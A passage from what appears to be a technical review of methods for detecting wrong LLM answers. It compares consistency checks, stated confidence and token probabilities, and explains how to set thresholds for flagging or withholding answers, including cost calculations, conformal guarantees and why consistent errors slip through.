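Here *p* is the probability that the answer is right. The tester fits both regressions on some of the questions, predicts the others, and compares the AUROCs or the numbers of wrong predictions. The predictions must be for held-out questions because an extra variable never worsens the fit to the questions used for fitting, even if it is random noise. If the second regression predicts no better than the first, the consistency check adds nothing to the model's confidence. The same approach can take many more inputs. For instance, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Self-Queries* (2025) trains a predictor on a model's answers to follow-up questions.

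Difficulty can mislead the tester in the same way as confidence. If "easy" replaces "high confidence" in the table, the first check seems to detect errors only because easy questions produce answers that are both stable and right. Such a check still has some use, since testers rarely know beforehand which questions are hard. But it will fail on questions of equal difficulty, and a simpler sign of difficulty, such as the subject, might work as well. To control for difficulty, researchers add a measure of it to both regressions or compare answers only within groups of similar difficulty. One such measure is the share of other models that got the question right.

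### Stated confidence is easy to beat

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple builds into its devices and opens to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, but it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). Three small open models did about as badly (0.47 to 0.52).

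The audit then compared several signals on trivia questions and school arithmetic problems. Only the last signal in the table needs more than one reply.

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Balance of hedging and verifying phrases in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both of the above | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the reply | 0.513 | 0.680 |
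| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length predicts correctness only on arithmetic, where harder problems need more working. Pandey and colleagues interpret it as a sign of difficulty. Difficulty may also explain part of the five samples' 0.789, but that is 0.108 higher than the score for length, and the gap is larger on trivia.

When the model answered all 103 trivia questions, it got 44 right and 59 wrong. When the system withheld answers on which the five samples disagreed, it answered 29 questions and got 24 right and 5 wrong. Withholding answers avoided 54 wrong ones but lost 20 right ones.

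The audit's most striking result deserves less weight because it comes from a set of questions that were all unanswerable. Each had a false premise, such as a question about a person who never existed. Withholding cut confident inventions from 75% of answers to 3%, but a system that refused to answer anything would have scored 0%.

Wu and colleagues also found stated confidence close to useless, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54 on six benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, four of the 16 models had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, and their calibration errors match what they would be if the models had always stated 100% confidence.

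### Combining stated confidence with repeated runs

Whether consistency predicts correctness better than stated confidence is a separate question from whether combining the two helps. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested the combination on agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools. These agents searched for and opened Wikipedia paragraphs, and each question required facts from more than one paragraph. Consistency meant how similar repeated runs of the same task were, so the study tested a form of resampling and did not use related questions.

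A test on 100 questions, with five runs each, used logistic regression to combine consistency with the confidence number the model stated after each run. Five-fold cross-validation split the questions into five parts and predicted each part from the other four.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, consistency | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.522 | 0.651 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.734 | 0.727 |
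| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.481 | 0.739 | 0.701 |

Adding consistency to stated confidence raised the AUROC by between 0.12 and 0.22. Adding stated confidence to consistency lowered it slightly, which can happen when a useless variable is added to a model fitted on only 100 questions. Mehta concludes that consistency already contains whatever stated confidence could predict. But stated confidence predicted almost nothing, so this was an easy test, and a comparison with token probabilities would have been harder.

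### How much of the link is difficulty

In the full study, four models attempted 200 questions ten times each. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. Accuracy was 18 to 45 percentage points higher on the consistent questions, depending on the model.

To control for difficulty, the study sorted the questions into three groups by the average accuracy of all four models. The table shows how much higher accuracy was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

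| Model | All 200 questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

The lead of consistent questions shrinks within every group for all four models. For Claude, it nearly disappears on the easy questions, where accuracy exceeded 90% whether or not its runs were consistent. The negative figures for hard questions seem to come from strict marking, which counted "Pasek and Paul" as wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient measure, scores were 9 to 16 points higher on consistent questions.

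Mehta also calculated the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy with difficulty held fixed. It was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. More varied runs therefore still tended to be less accurate for Gemini and, weakly, for GPT-5 and Llama. The control may be slightly too strict, because each model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty score. Holding that score fixed also removes some of the variation in accuracy that consistency is supposed to predict.

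What is compared between runs also matters. Answering only when three runs gave the same final answer raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only 1 point for Gemini. Yet Gemini's errors were the easiest to detect by counting the different action sequences (AUROC 0.775). Gemini probably often reached the same wrong answer through different actions, which comparing final answers can't reveal.

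### Against token probabilities

Xiao and colleagues, whose work supplied the average similarities in the first section, consider a stronger rival to consistency than stated confidence. They test three versions of the "consistency hypothesis", the assumption behind most resampling methods. In the first, a correct reply is more similar to other correct replies than a wrong reply is. In the second, correct replies resemble one another more than wrong replies do. In the third, a correct reply is more similar to all the other replies than a wrong reply is. Only the third version helps a tester, because the tester doesn't know which replies are right.

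To see how far the hypothesis holds for small numbers of questions, they divided each dataset into groups and counted the groups in which a statistical test found a significant difference. On one set of factual questions, fewer than 60% of the groups showed a significant difference until each group contained more than five questions. This is partly because a question whose replies are all right or all wrong offers nothing to compare. Still, the result shows that the evidence is much weaker for one question than for a dataset.

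For the scores based on similarity to the other replies, the researchers drew 30 replies per question, five at each of six temperatures, from models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. The table compares these scores with two signals based on token probabilities.

| Signal | AUROC, questions about a passage | AUROC, database queries | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
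| Probability that the answer is true | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Average similarity to the other replies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| The same, with a harmonic mean | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The harmonic mean lowers the score sharply when a reply differs from even a few of the others. Similarity beat token probability by 0.06 to 0.14 but used 30 times as many replies. Part of the lead probably comes from wording, because token probability is split between "Rio" and "Rio de Janeiro", while the similarity measure counts them as similar replies.

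A fourth competing method in the same comparison, which also measured how far each reply was from the rest, has AUROCs of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.20. AUROCs this far below 0.5 mean that the method ranks answers well but in reverse order. Reversing its scores gives 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, which roughly matches the new method on two of the three datasets. Xiao and colleagues did not fit a regression with both token probability and similarity, so their results show which signal is better on its own but not how much the two overlap.

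They also found that the hypothesis held less well for a model fine-tuned to write database queries than for one that had only seen examples in its prompt. They suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers vary less. If so, agreement may be less informative after a model has had more training on a task.

### Adding a neutral sentence

Wu and colleagues propose cross-contextual consistency, a method that changes the text around a question without changing the question. A language model writes a short sentence on the same topic that neither supports nor contradicts any answer. For a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, the sentence is "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." The model under test answers the original question 30 times and the version with an added sentence 30 times, using up to 30 different sentences. A neutral sentence shouldn't change the answer,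 so the method treats a change in the answers as a sign of error.

The score compares three shares of matching pairs:

score = 1 − ½ · (A₁ + A₂ − 2B)

A₁ is the share of matching pairs among the original replies, A₂ is the same share among the replies with an added sentence, and B is the share of matching pairs when one reply comes from each set. If every original reply is "Rio" and every reply with an added sentence is "Brasília", then A₁ and A₂ are 1, B is 0, and the score is 0. If all 60 replies are "Rio", the score is 1.

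This formula can give a high score to a model that is undecided. Suppose the model answers "Rio" half the time and "Brasília" half the time, with or without the sentence. All three shares are then about 0.5, and the score is 1. Wu and colleagues also tried using B alone, which would give this model 0.5. On SimpleQA, B alone had an AUROC of 0.813, against 0.823 for the full formula. A tester who copies the method should probably use B, which is simpler and avoids this problem.

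The study tested 16 main models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on the six benchmarks from the earlier comparison of rewording and resampling. Stated confidence scored 0.532 on SVAMP and 0.490 on SimpleQA, far below the other signals. The table compares the neutral sentence with resampling, the strongest alternative.

| Benchmark | AUROC, neutral sentence | Lead over resampling |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.079 |
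| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.056 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.847 | 0.035 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.031 |
| School statistics questions | 0.597 | 0.020 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.015 |

The neutral sentence came first on every benchmark, but its lead was usually small and varied across models. On SimpleQA, plain resampling did better for 5 of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models. No signal worked well on the statistics questions, which required single-letter answers. The neutral sentence averaged 0.597, with scores ranging from 0.49 for two small models to 0.79 for the largest Llama model.

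The lead is hard to interpret because the researchers ran the competing methods themselves and don't state how many replies those methods used. Their own method uses 60 replies per question, so if resampling had only 30, some of the lead may come from the larger sample. They report that a model's measured behaviour settles after about 20 samples, which suggests that the effect is small, but a fair comparison would give resampling 60 replies to the unchanged question.

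The study counted an answer as correct if the model got the question right in at least half of its samples, so the AUROCs measure how well a score identifies questions that the model usually answers correctly. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the study counts its answer as correct, but a single reply will be wrong 40% of the time. The study also doesn't control for difficulty or combine the scores in a regression, so it doesn't show what the neutral sentence adds to resampling.

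Paraphrasing scores worse than resampling on all six benchmarks, but these results are poor evidence that rewording does worse, because the paraphrasing figures look as if someone derived them from the resampling figures. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 lower than for resampling for each of the 16 models. On SimpleQA, the gap varies between models, but each model's calibration error, AUROC and two precision-recall scores all differ from the resampling figures by the same amount, to within about 0.001. These four metrics measure different things, so separate experiments would not shift them all equally.

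The added sentences need not be carefully written. On SimpleQA, sentences from a small open model gave an AUROC of 0.833, and random snippets of web text gave 0.801, still slightly above resampling. The added sentences also didn't change the models' overall accuracy on the statistics questions, as they might have if they had given away answers.

### What the extra calls buy

The signals differ greatly in cost. The table counts the calls needed beyond the original answer.

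| Signal | Extra calls for one answer |
|---|---|
| Token probability | None |
| Probability that the answer is true | 1 |
| Negation check | 1 |
| Sub-questions of a two-part question | 4 (one to split it, two to answer, one to compare) |
| Agreement among five samples | 4, plus comparisons |
| Five filtered rewordings | 16 |
| Neutral sentence, as tested | 59 replies, 30 sentences and up to 1,770 comparisons |

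Simple answers such as numbers or option letters can be compared without a model, which makes the last three rows much cheaper. Requesting the samples at the same time saves time but not money. For the agents, Mehta puts the cost of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, three times as much as one run. Pandey and colleagues point out that on a phone, the extra samples use battery and add delay.

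Sub-questions seem most likely to justify the extra model calls, because they improved predictions in experiments by Bottman and colleagues even when the regression already included agreement among ten samples. Rewording adds less. In the PopQA experiment, combining it with resampling corrected about one more prediction in 100 than resampling alone. The theory of Yang and colleagues offers a reason, since the share of rewordings that yield an answer roughly equals the probability the model already gives that answer. Rewording should therefore provide much of the same information as token probabilities, and may be a reasonable substitute for testers who can't read them.

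The test for added value lets a tester calculate how many extra calls a check uses for each error it finds, though no single figure settles whether those calls are worthwhile. In the table of 1,000 answers, 600 are high-confidence, and 60 of those are wrong. A check that needs five extra calls per answer takes 3,000 calls to cover all 600. The first check flags 60 answers, but only 6 of them are wrong, as many as the tester would expect from picking 60 of the 600 at random. The second check also flags 60 answers, of which 20 are wrong, so it uses 150 calls and raises two false alarms for each error it finds.

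## Choosing when to flag an answer or abstain

The tester has to decide how much disagreement between answers to related questions counts as a fail, and whether the system should send a failed answer to a person for review or withhold it. Both decisions depend on how often right and wrong answers pass the check, which the tester can only learn from questions with known answers.

### From a labelled sample to a rule

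1. Draw questions at random from the real task and find their correct answers.
2. Run the model and the checks with the settings planned for real use.
3. Count the right and wrong answers that pass and fail. If the check gives a score, repeat the count at several thresholds.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, or the one that keeps the most answers within an error limit.
5. Apply that threshold to a second labelled sample. Report the error rate among passing answers and the share of all errors that pass.

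The second sample matters because the threshold that looks best on the first sample may look best partly by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a safety reserve for this reason.

The sample has to contain enough wrong answers. If a model is wrong 9% of the time, 200 labelled answers include about 18 errors. If 11 of them pass, the estimated pass rate for wrong answers is 61%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 83%. Narrowing this to 10 points either way takes about 90 errors, which means labelling about 1,000 answers.

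Adding extra wrong answers to the sample saves some of this work, because the pass rates for right and wrong answers are measured separately. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, used sets of 100 labelled mathematics answers and swapped in wrong ones until each set had at least eight wrong answers. Such a sample can't be used to estimate the model's accuracy, since right answers made up an average of 92% of those sets but 96% of the full collection.

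Wrong labels also distort the result. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), the judge that labelled the data missed 9 of 28 unsupported claims, so the measured error rates are too low.

### A worked case from financial exams

The counts for step 3 come from the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, described in the first section. They cover 23,170 observations of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a passing score of 0.8.

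| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 | 21,156 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 | 2,014 |
| Total | 20,792 | 2,378 | 23,170 |

The figures in the first section come from these counts. The flag catches 40% of the errors (801 of 2,014), and 34% of the flagged answers are wrong (801 of 2,378). The error rate is 8.7% across all answers and 5.8% among the 90% that are not flagged.

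Raising the threshold above 0.8 barely helps. Wrong answers that pass make up 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.5, 5.2% at 0.8 and 5.05% at 1.0, so the flag catches about 17%, 40% and 42% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors are not borderline cases. But the scoring formula is part of the reason the results change so little. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, the score can only be 1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 flags the same answers. With nine variants instead of three, one differing answer would give a score of 0.86, and the tester would have more distinct thresholds to choose from.

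The same threshold works very differently on the four datasets. Two come from the Chartered Financial Analyst exams (CFA) and one from the Chartered Market Technician exam (CMT). The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables and has no answer options.

| Dataset | Errors | Errors that pass | Share of errors that pass | Wrong and passing, share of all observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
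| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% | 3.8% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% | 5.2% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% | 5.4% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% | 7.5% |

These figures imply an overall error rate of 8% to 9% on each of the four datasets, but the check caught half of the errors on CFA Level 1 and only a sixth on FinQA.

The next table shows the wrong answers that passed, grouped by kind of variant. The first two columns give them as a share of all observations of each kind, and the last column shows how many of them came with identical answers to all versions of the question.

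| Variant | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.5 | Identical answers, of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text added | 7.8% | 9.7% | 0 of 67 |
| True context added | 9.5% | 5.3% | 193 of 258 |
| Rewording | 6.4% | 5.3% | 113 of 165 |
| Symmetric conditions swapped | 6.3% | 4.4% | 53 of 57 |
| Same question, different reasoning prompts | 5.0% | 4.9% | 122 of 175 |
| Options reordered | 5.3% | 4.4% | 136 of 136 |
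| Wrong options reworded | 5.5% | 3.5% | 80 of 80 |
| Translation | 4.3% | 4.0% | 93 of 117 |
| Options relabelled | 3.9% | 4.4% | 116 of 116 |
| Negation | 0.2% | 6.3% | 36 of 42 |

No kind of variant stands out as one to use or avoid. The study doesn't give the total number of errors for each kind, so readers can't calculate what share each kind catches.

The negation row needs checking because the rate for GPT 5.5 is 26 times the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, while the two models' rates in the other rows differ by less than a factor of two. In any negation check, the scorer has to convert the answers to account for the negation before comparing them. If the 36 sets of identical answers were identical before conversion, the models contradicted themselves and the score counted the contradictions as passes. Zhang and colleagues mention that the models may have overlooked the negation, which would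 fit this reading.

The row for irrelevant text is also odd. A multiple-choice answer passes only if all four answers are identical, yet none of the 67 cases had identical answers. The two rows cover only 109 of the 1,213 errors that pass, so the totals may be roughly right. Still, a tester copying the method should read a few dozen negation cases by hand.

The 23,170 observations come from about 800 questions, or 29 per question. Lee and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.45 between errors on answers to the same problem. With that correlation, 29 answers to one question carry about as much information as two independent answers (29 / (1 + 28 × 0.45) = 2.1). The margin of error on the 5.8% would then be about 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.3.

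### What a missed error costs

An answer is worth reviewing when the chance that it is wrong, times the cost of an undetected error, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs 1 and an undetected error costs 10. In the finance study, a flagged answer has a 34% chance of being wrong, so releasing it has an expected loss of 0.34 × 10 = 3.4, more than the cost of a review. A passing answer has a 5.8% chance of being wrong, so releasing it has an expected loss of about 0.6, less than a review costs. If an undetected error costs 20, the expected loss for a passing answer rises to about 1.2, and those answers are worth reviewing too.

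The table shows the total cost for 1,000 answers.

| Cost of an undetected error | Review nothing | Review flagged answers | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 174 | 207 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 869 | 626 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,738 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged answers is cheapest when an undetected error costs between about 3 and 17 times as much as a review. Outside that range the check is useless, because the tester should review either every answer or none. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80% and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, reviewing a passing answer saves on average only 0.93 times what the review costs, so it isn't worthwhile.

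The rule for withholding answers is similar, but the downside is losing right answers. If withholding a right answer is a loss of 1 and releasing a wrong one is a loss of 10, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being wrong.

### Reading a coverage and selective-risk curve

When a check gives a score, a tester can compare every possible threshold on one curve. The curve plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage, the share of questions answered. At full coverage, it shows the model's overall error rate. As coverage shrinks, the error rate falls if the score is useful and stays flat if the score carries no information. The curve is noisy at low coverage because it is based on few answers.

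*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a common summary of this curve, the area under it. The area averages over coverage levels the tester would never use, so it is better to compare methods at the planned coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) makes this comparison for models that verify their own answers. On school science questions at 50% coverage, one small model had an error rate of 32% with self-verification and 46% with average token probability. On TruthfulQA, self-verification made two other models perform worse.

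Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, reports results for a full range of thresholds for a method based on sub-questions. The model lists the facts it needs, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches the threshold. The method measures the model's stated confidence in these facts and does not test whether two answers are consistent. The table shows averages for 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

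| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step prompt) | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 11.5% | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 11.2% | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.9 |

The cost rule applies to each step along the curve. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 withholds 6.1 more answers per 100 questions and removes 1.6 wrong ones, so about 26% of the newly withheld answers were wrong. This figure is approximate because the model writes its answer after passing the threshold and may change it. The step is worthwhile if an error costs 10 times as much as a review, but not if it costs 3 times as much. At 0.9, the models would have correctly answered about 69% of the questions they declined.

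### Combining several checks

A tester with two checks can accept answers that pass both, or answers that pass at least one. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A rewording check and a negation check each pass 90% of the right answers, but the rewording check passes 30% of the wrong ones and the negation check passes 50%.

| Rule | Answers that pass | Selective risk | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
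| Rewording check only | 78 | 7.7% | 8 |
| Must pass both, checks independent | 68 | 4.4% | 15 |
| Must pass both, negation check misses every error that rewording misses | 71 | 8.5% | 15 |
| Must pass at least one, checks independent | 92 | 14.1% | 1 |

Requiring both checks helps only if the negation check catches errors that rewording misses. Otherwise it rejects more right answers, and the error rate among the accepted answers rises. Şenol's strictest variant, which required an answer to pass three confidence tests, had an error rate of 10.4% at 86.5% coverage, no better than the single average.

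A weighted score keeps more information than a strict rule. Passing a check adds ln(s/w) to the log-odds that the answer is right, and failing it adds ln((1−s)/(1−w)), where s and w are the check's pass rates for right and wrong answers. The log-odds start at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Passing the rewording check adds 1.10 and failing the negation check subtracts 1.61, which leaves 0.88, or a 71% chance that the answer is right. An answer that fails the rewording check and passes the negation check has only a 51% chance, but a rule that requires both passes would treat the two answers the same.

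Adding the log-odds assumes that the checks are independent. The logistic regression from the previous section avoids this assumption by learning the weights from labelled answers. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 100 labelled answers to combine 19 scores for two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. A linear combination of calibrated scores matched or beat the best single score in all four tests, while a decision tree did far worse. Another option is a simple average, which *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses to score synonym and antonym variants, counting "not sure" as 0.5.

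Checks also differ in how much computation they need. Lee and colleagues measured how often each check agreed with right and wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. In their backward probe, a kind of round trip, one model sees the problem and the proposed answer and writes reasoning that leads to that answer, and a second model works out an answer from that reasoning. The table gives the figures for one run of each check.

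| Check | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward probe, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 10.8% | 1,034 |
| Solving the problem again, 8 billion parameters | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 |
| Solving it again, 1.7 billion parameters | 79.5% | 10.6% | 4,801 |
| Model's probability that the answer is correct | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 |
| Average token probability | 61.9% | 30.3% | 0 |

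Such figures let a tester design a cascade, in which a check that takes little computing settles the clear cases and a more demanding check handles the rest. In one of Lee and colleagues' cascades, the small model solves the problem three times. The cascade accepts the answer if all three solutions agree with it and rejects it if none does. Otherwise the larger model solves the problem repeatedly until two solutions agree with the answer or a set number disagree. In three of five tests on a held-out answer generator, a cascade of this kind was the acceptable rule that used the least computing. The selected rules used less than a third as much computing as repeated solving with the larger model, measured in tokens weighted by model size.

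### Rules with a guaranteed error rate

Lee and colleagues selected their rules with a method called Learn-then-Test, which can guarantee that the error rate among released answers is below a target α, except for a small chance δ that the labelled sample was misleading. If n labelled answers pass and e of them are wrong, the rule qualifies when

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ e) ≤ δ

The left side is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. Suppose the target is 10%, δ is 5%, and 200 labelled answers pass. The rule qualifies with 12 errors, which have a 3.2% chance, but not with 13, which have a 5.7% chance. The tester therefore has to observe an error rate of at most 6% to guarantee 10%. A tester who tries five thresholds must divide δ by five, which lowers the limit to 10 errors.

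At their strictest target, 0.5%, Lee and colleagues found that rules chosen without correcting for trying several rules qualified every time but exceeded the target on new answers. With the correction, only a third of the tests produced a qualifying rule, and none exceeded the target. Most of the tests that produced no qualifying rule had too few labelled answers. With 23 candidate rules, a rule needs at least 1,224 passing answers with no errors to qualify at 0.5%, and ten of the 15 tests had fewer than 1,170 labelled answers.

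At a target error rate of 1.5%, the selected rules released 76% of answers, and the error rate stayed below the target in all 15 tests. Without any check, the error rate was 4.3%. In every test, the rule that released the most answers relied on solving the problem again, a form of resampling. Of the seven checks, only the three backward probes, one for each model size, use a related question, and none of them gave the highest coverage.

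To guarantee a target error rate α, a system whose model has error rate μ must also withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers, even with a perfect score that withholds only wrong ones, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026). In the finance study, a perfect score would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% by withholding 3% of answers, while the consistency check withheld 10%. Kotte tested scores based on token probabilities, repeated samples and the completeness of the output. At targets below 20%, at most 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target qualified for a guarantee.

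*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee for a related-question check. Its system samples eight answers to a medical exam question. On one benchmark, all eight agreed on 746 questions, but the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them, so resampling agreement could not separate the wrong answers from the right ones. The system then searches for documents that argue against the answer and asks the question again with those documents included. Wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for right answers. A second signal measures whether the reasons given for the eight answers support one another.

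With a target error rate of 15%, the resulting rule answered 55% of these questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Without any check, the error rate was 13.4%, already below the target. About 19% of the withheld answers were wrong, so the rule withheld roughly four correct answers for each error it avoided. Many of these abstentions were due to the small labelled sample, since the share of questions answered rose to about 90% with more labelled questions from the same field.

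The word "guarantee" means different things in different papers. Some guarantees hold only on average over many possible labelled samples. One such rule in *Calibration Is Not Verification* met its 10% target on about 60% of individual splits of the data. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which uses votes among repeated samples, limits the chance that the system answers a question and gets it wrong, counted over all questions, including those it doesn't answer. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of only 5% by this measure.

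### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold set using one model and one set of questions may not suit others. On CFA Level 1, wrong answers that passed at a threshold of 0.8 made up 5.2% of observations for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.5% for GPT 5.5. On FinQA, wrong answers that passed made up 7.5% of all observations, so the error rate among passing answers must be at least 7.5%. A tester who promised an error rate of at most 6% based on the pooled figure of 5.8% would break that promise on FinQA questions.

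Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with scores from token probabilities in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, using a single threshold led at least one group's error rate to exceed the limit in 47% of trials. Separate thresholds by subject and difficulty removed the violations on a school science benchmark for two of the three models, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

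Using a threshold on a different dataset from the one it was set on is riskier. In Kotte's experiments, the error rate exceeded the target on 14 of 16 transfers, all of them to data where the model's overall error rate was above the target. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of errors, then measured the gap between that share and the share actually caught. For a score based on the model's own probability that its answer is true, the average gap for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions was 3.5 points when the threshold came from other trivia questions and 25.5 points when it came from arithmetic problems. For a paraphrase check, the gap was 8 points even with a threshold from the same dataset, and 11 points with one from arithmetic problems.

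A threshold set on one task sometimes works on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and found that error rates on another roughly matched the targets. But the two collections were similar, and a tester can't know beforehand whether a new task is similar enough for the threshold to work. Fifty labelled answers from the new task will expose a large failure. If the threshold is supposed to give a 5% error rate and 8 of the first 50 passing answers are wrong, it has failed on the new task, because a true rate of 5% would produce that many errors less than 1% of the time.

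## Wrong answers that pass every check

A stricter threshold can't catch a wrong answer that is consistent with all the model's other answers. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, 5.8% of the answers that passed were wrong, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. These errors pass because the related answers depend on the same mistake as the original.

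### A false belief that fits together

Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that summer comes when the Earth is nearest to the Sun. The real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is nearest to the Sun in early January.

| Check | Question | Model's reply | Correct reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Does the Earth's distance from the Sun cause the seasons? | Yes | No | |
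| Negation | Is it false that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons? | No | Yes | Pass |
| Rewording | Why is summer warmer than winter? | The Earth is closer to the Sun | The Earth's axis tilts | Pass |
| Sub-question | In which month is the Earth closest to the Sun? | July | January | Pass |
| Separate fact | What season is it in Australia in July? | Winter | Winter | Fail |

The first four replies are wrong, and they agree because they all follow from the same explanation. A tester could add twenty more questions of this kind without finding a conflict. The question about Australia can reveal a conflict because the whole Earth is at the same distance from the Sun, so if distance caused the seasons, Australia would have summer in July too. A model can learn about Australian winters from weather reports and travel guides, so its answer doesn't depend on its explanation of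 the seasons.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often a model applies the same wrong method to a related question. The researchers turned the model's written reasoning into a program, changed a quantity in the question, and compared the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. A match shows that the model used the same method twice, whether or not the method is right. Of 579 wrong solutions they could test, 95 (16.4%) passed. If a model misreads a question the same way under every wording, its answer can pass both this test and a check that rewords the question. The researchers warn that a larger share of wrong solutions would pass if the model's errors were more systematic.

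### What produces consistent errors

Some answers that look like consistent errors are correct answers to flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These seven are extreme cases. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and Bradley considers the key correct for most questions.

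*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found six cases in which four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. In two of them, the answer was right and the grader had rejected its format. In another, all four models reported an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. Anyone estimating how often wrong answers pass should therefore first check the unanimous answers marked wrong by hand.

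It is also well documented that models favor certain option positions. Shuffling the options exposes this bias, but many errors remain. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested models on 1,700 questions, each with its options in eight different orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the same option in all eight orders on 46% of the questions, and 18% of those answers were wrong. Another model chose the same wrong option in all eight orders on 27% of all questions. Position bias can't explain these errors, because the position of the chosen option changed.

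Sometimes the wording of an option is enough to make the model choose it. Bradley asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, nine questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order and without the passage the questions were about. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. For at least one of those, it still strongly preferred that option when given only the list of options.

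The way a tester asks can also create agreement. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes an exploratory test that interrupted a small reasoning model while it was working on mathematics problems and asked for its answer so far. In 134 cases, repeated requests produced the same wrong answer. Two annotators judged that the model had settled on a wrong value in only 24.6% of these cases, that it had not yet reached an answer in 56.7%, and that the requested format had caused the error in 18.7%. A tester who limits the length of the reasoning may therefore mistake placeholders for settled answers.

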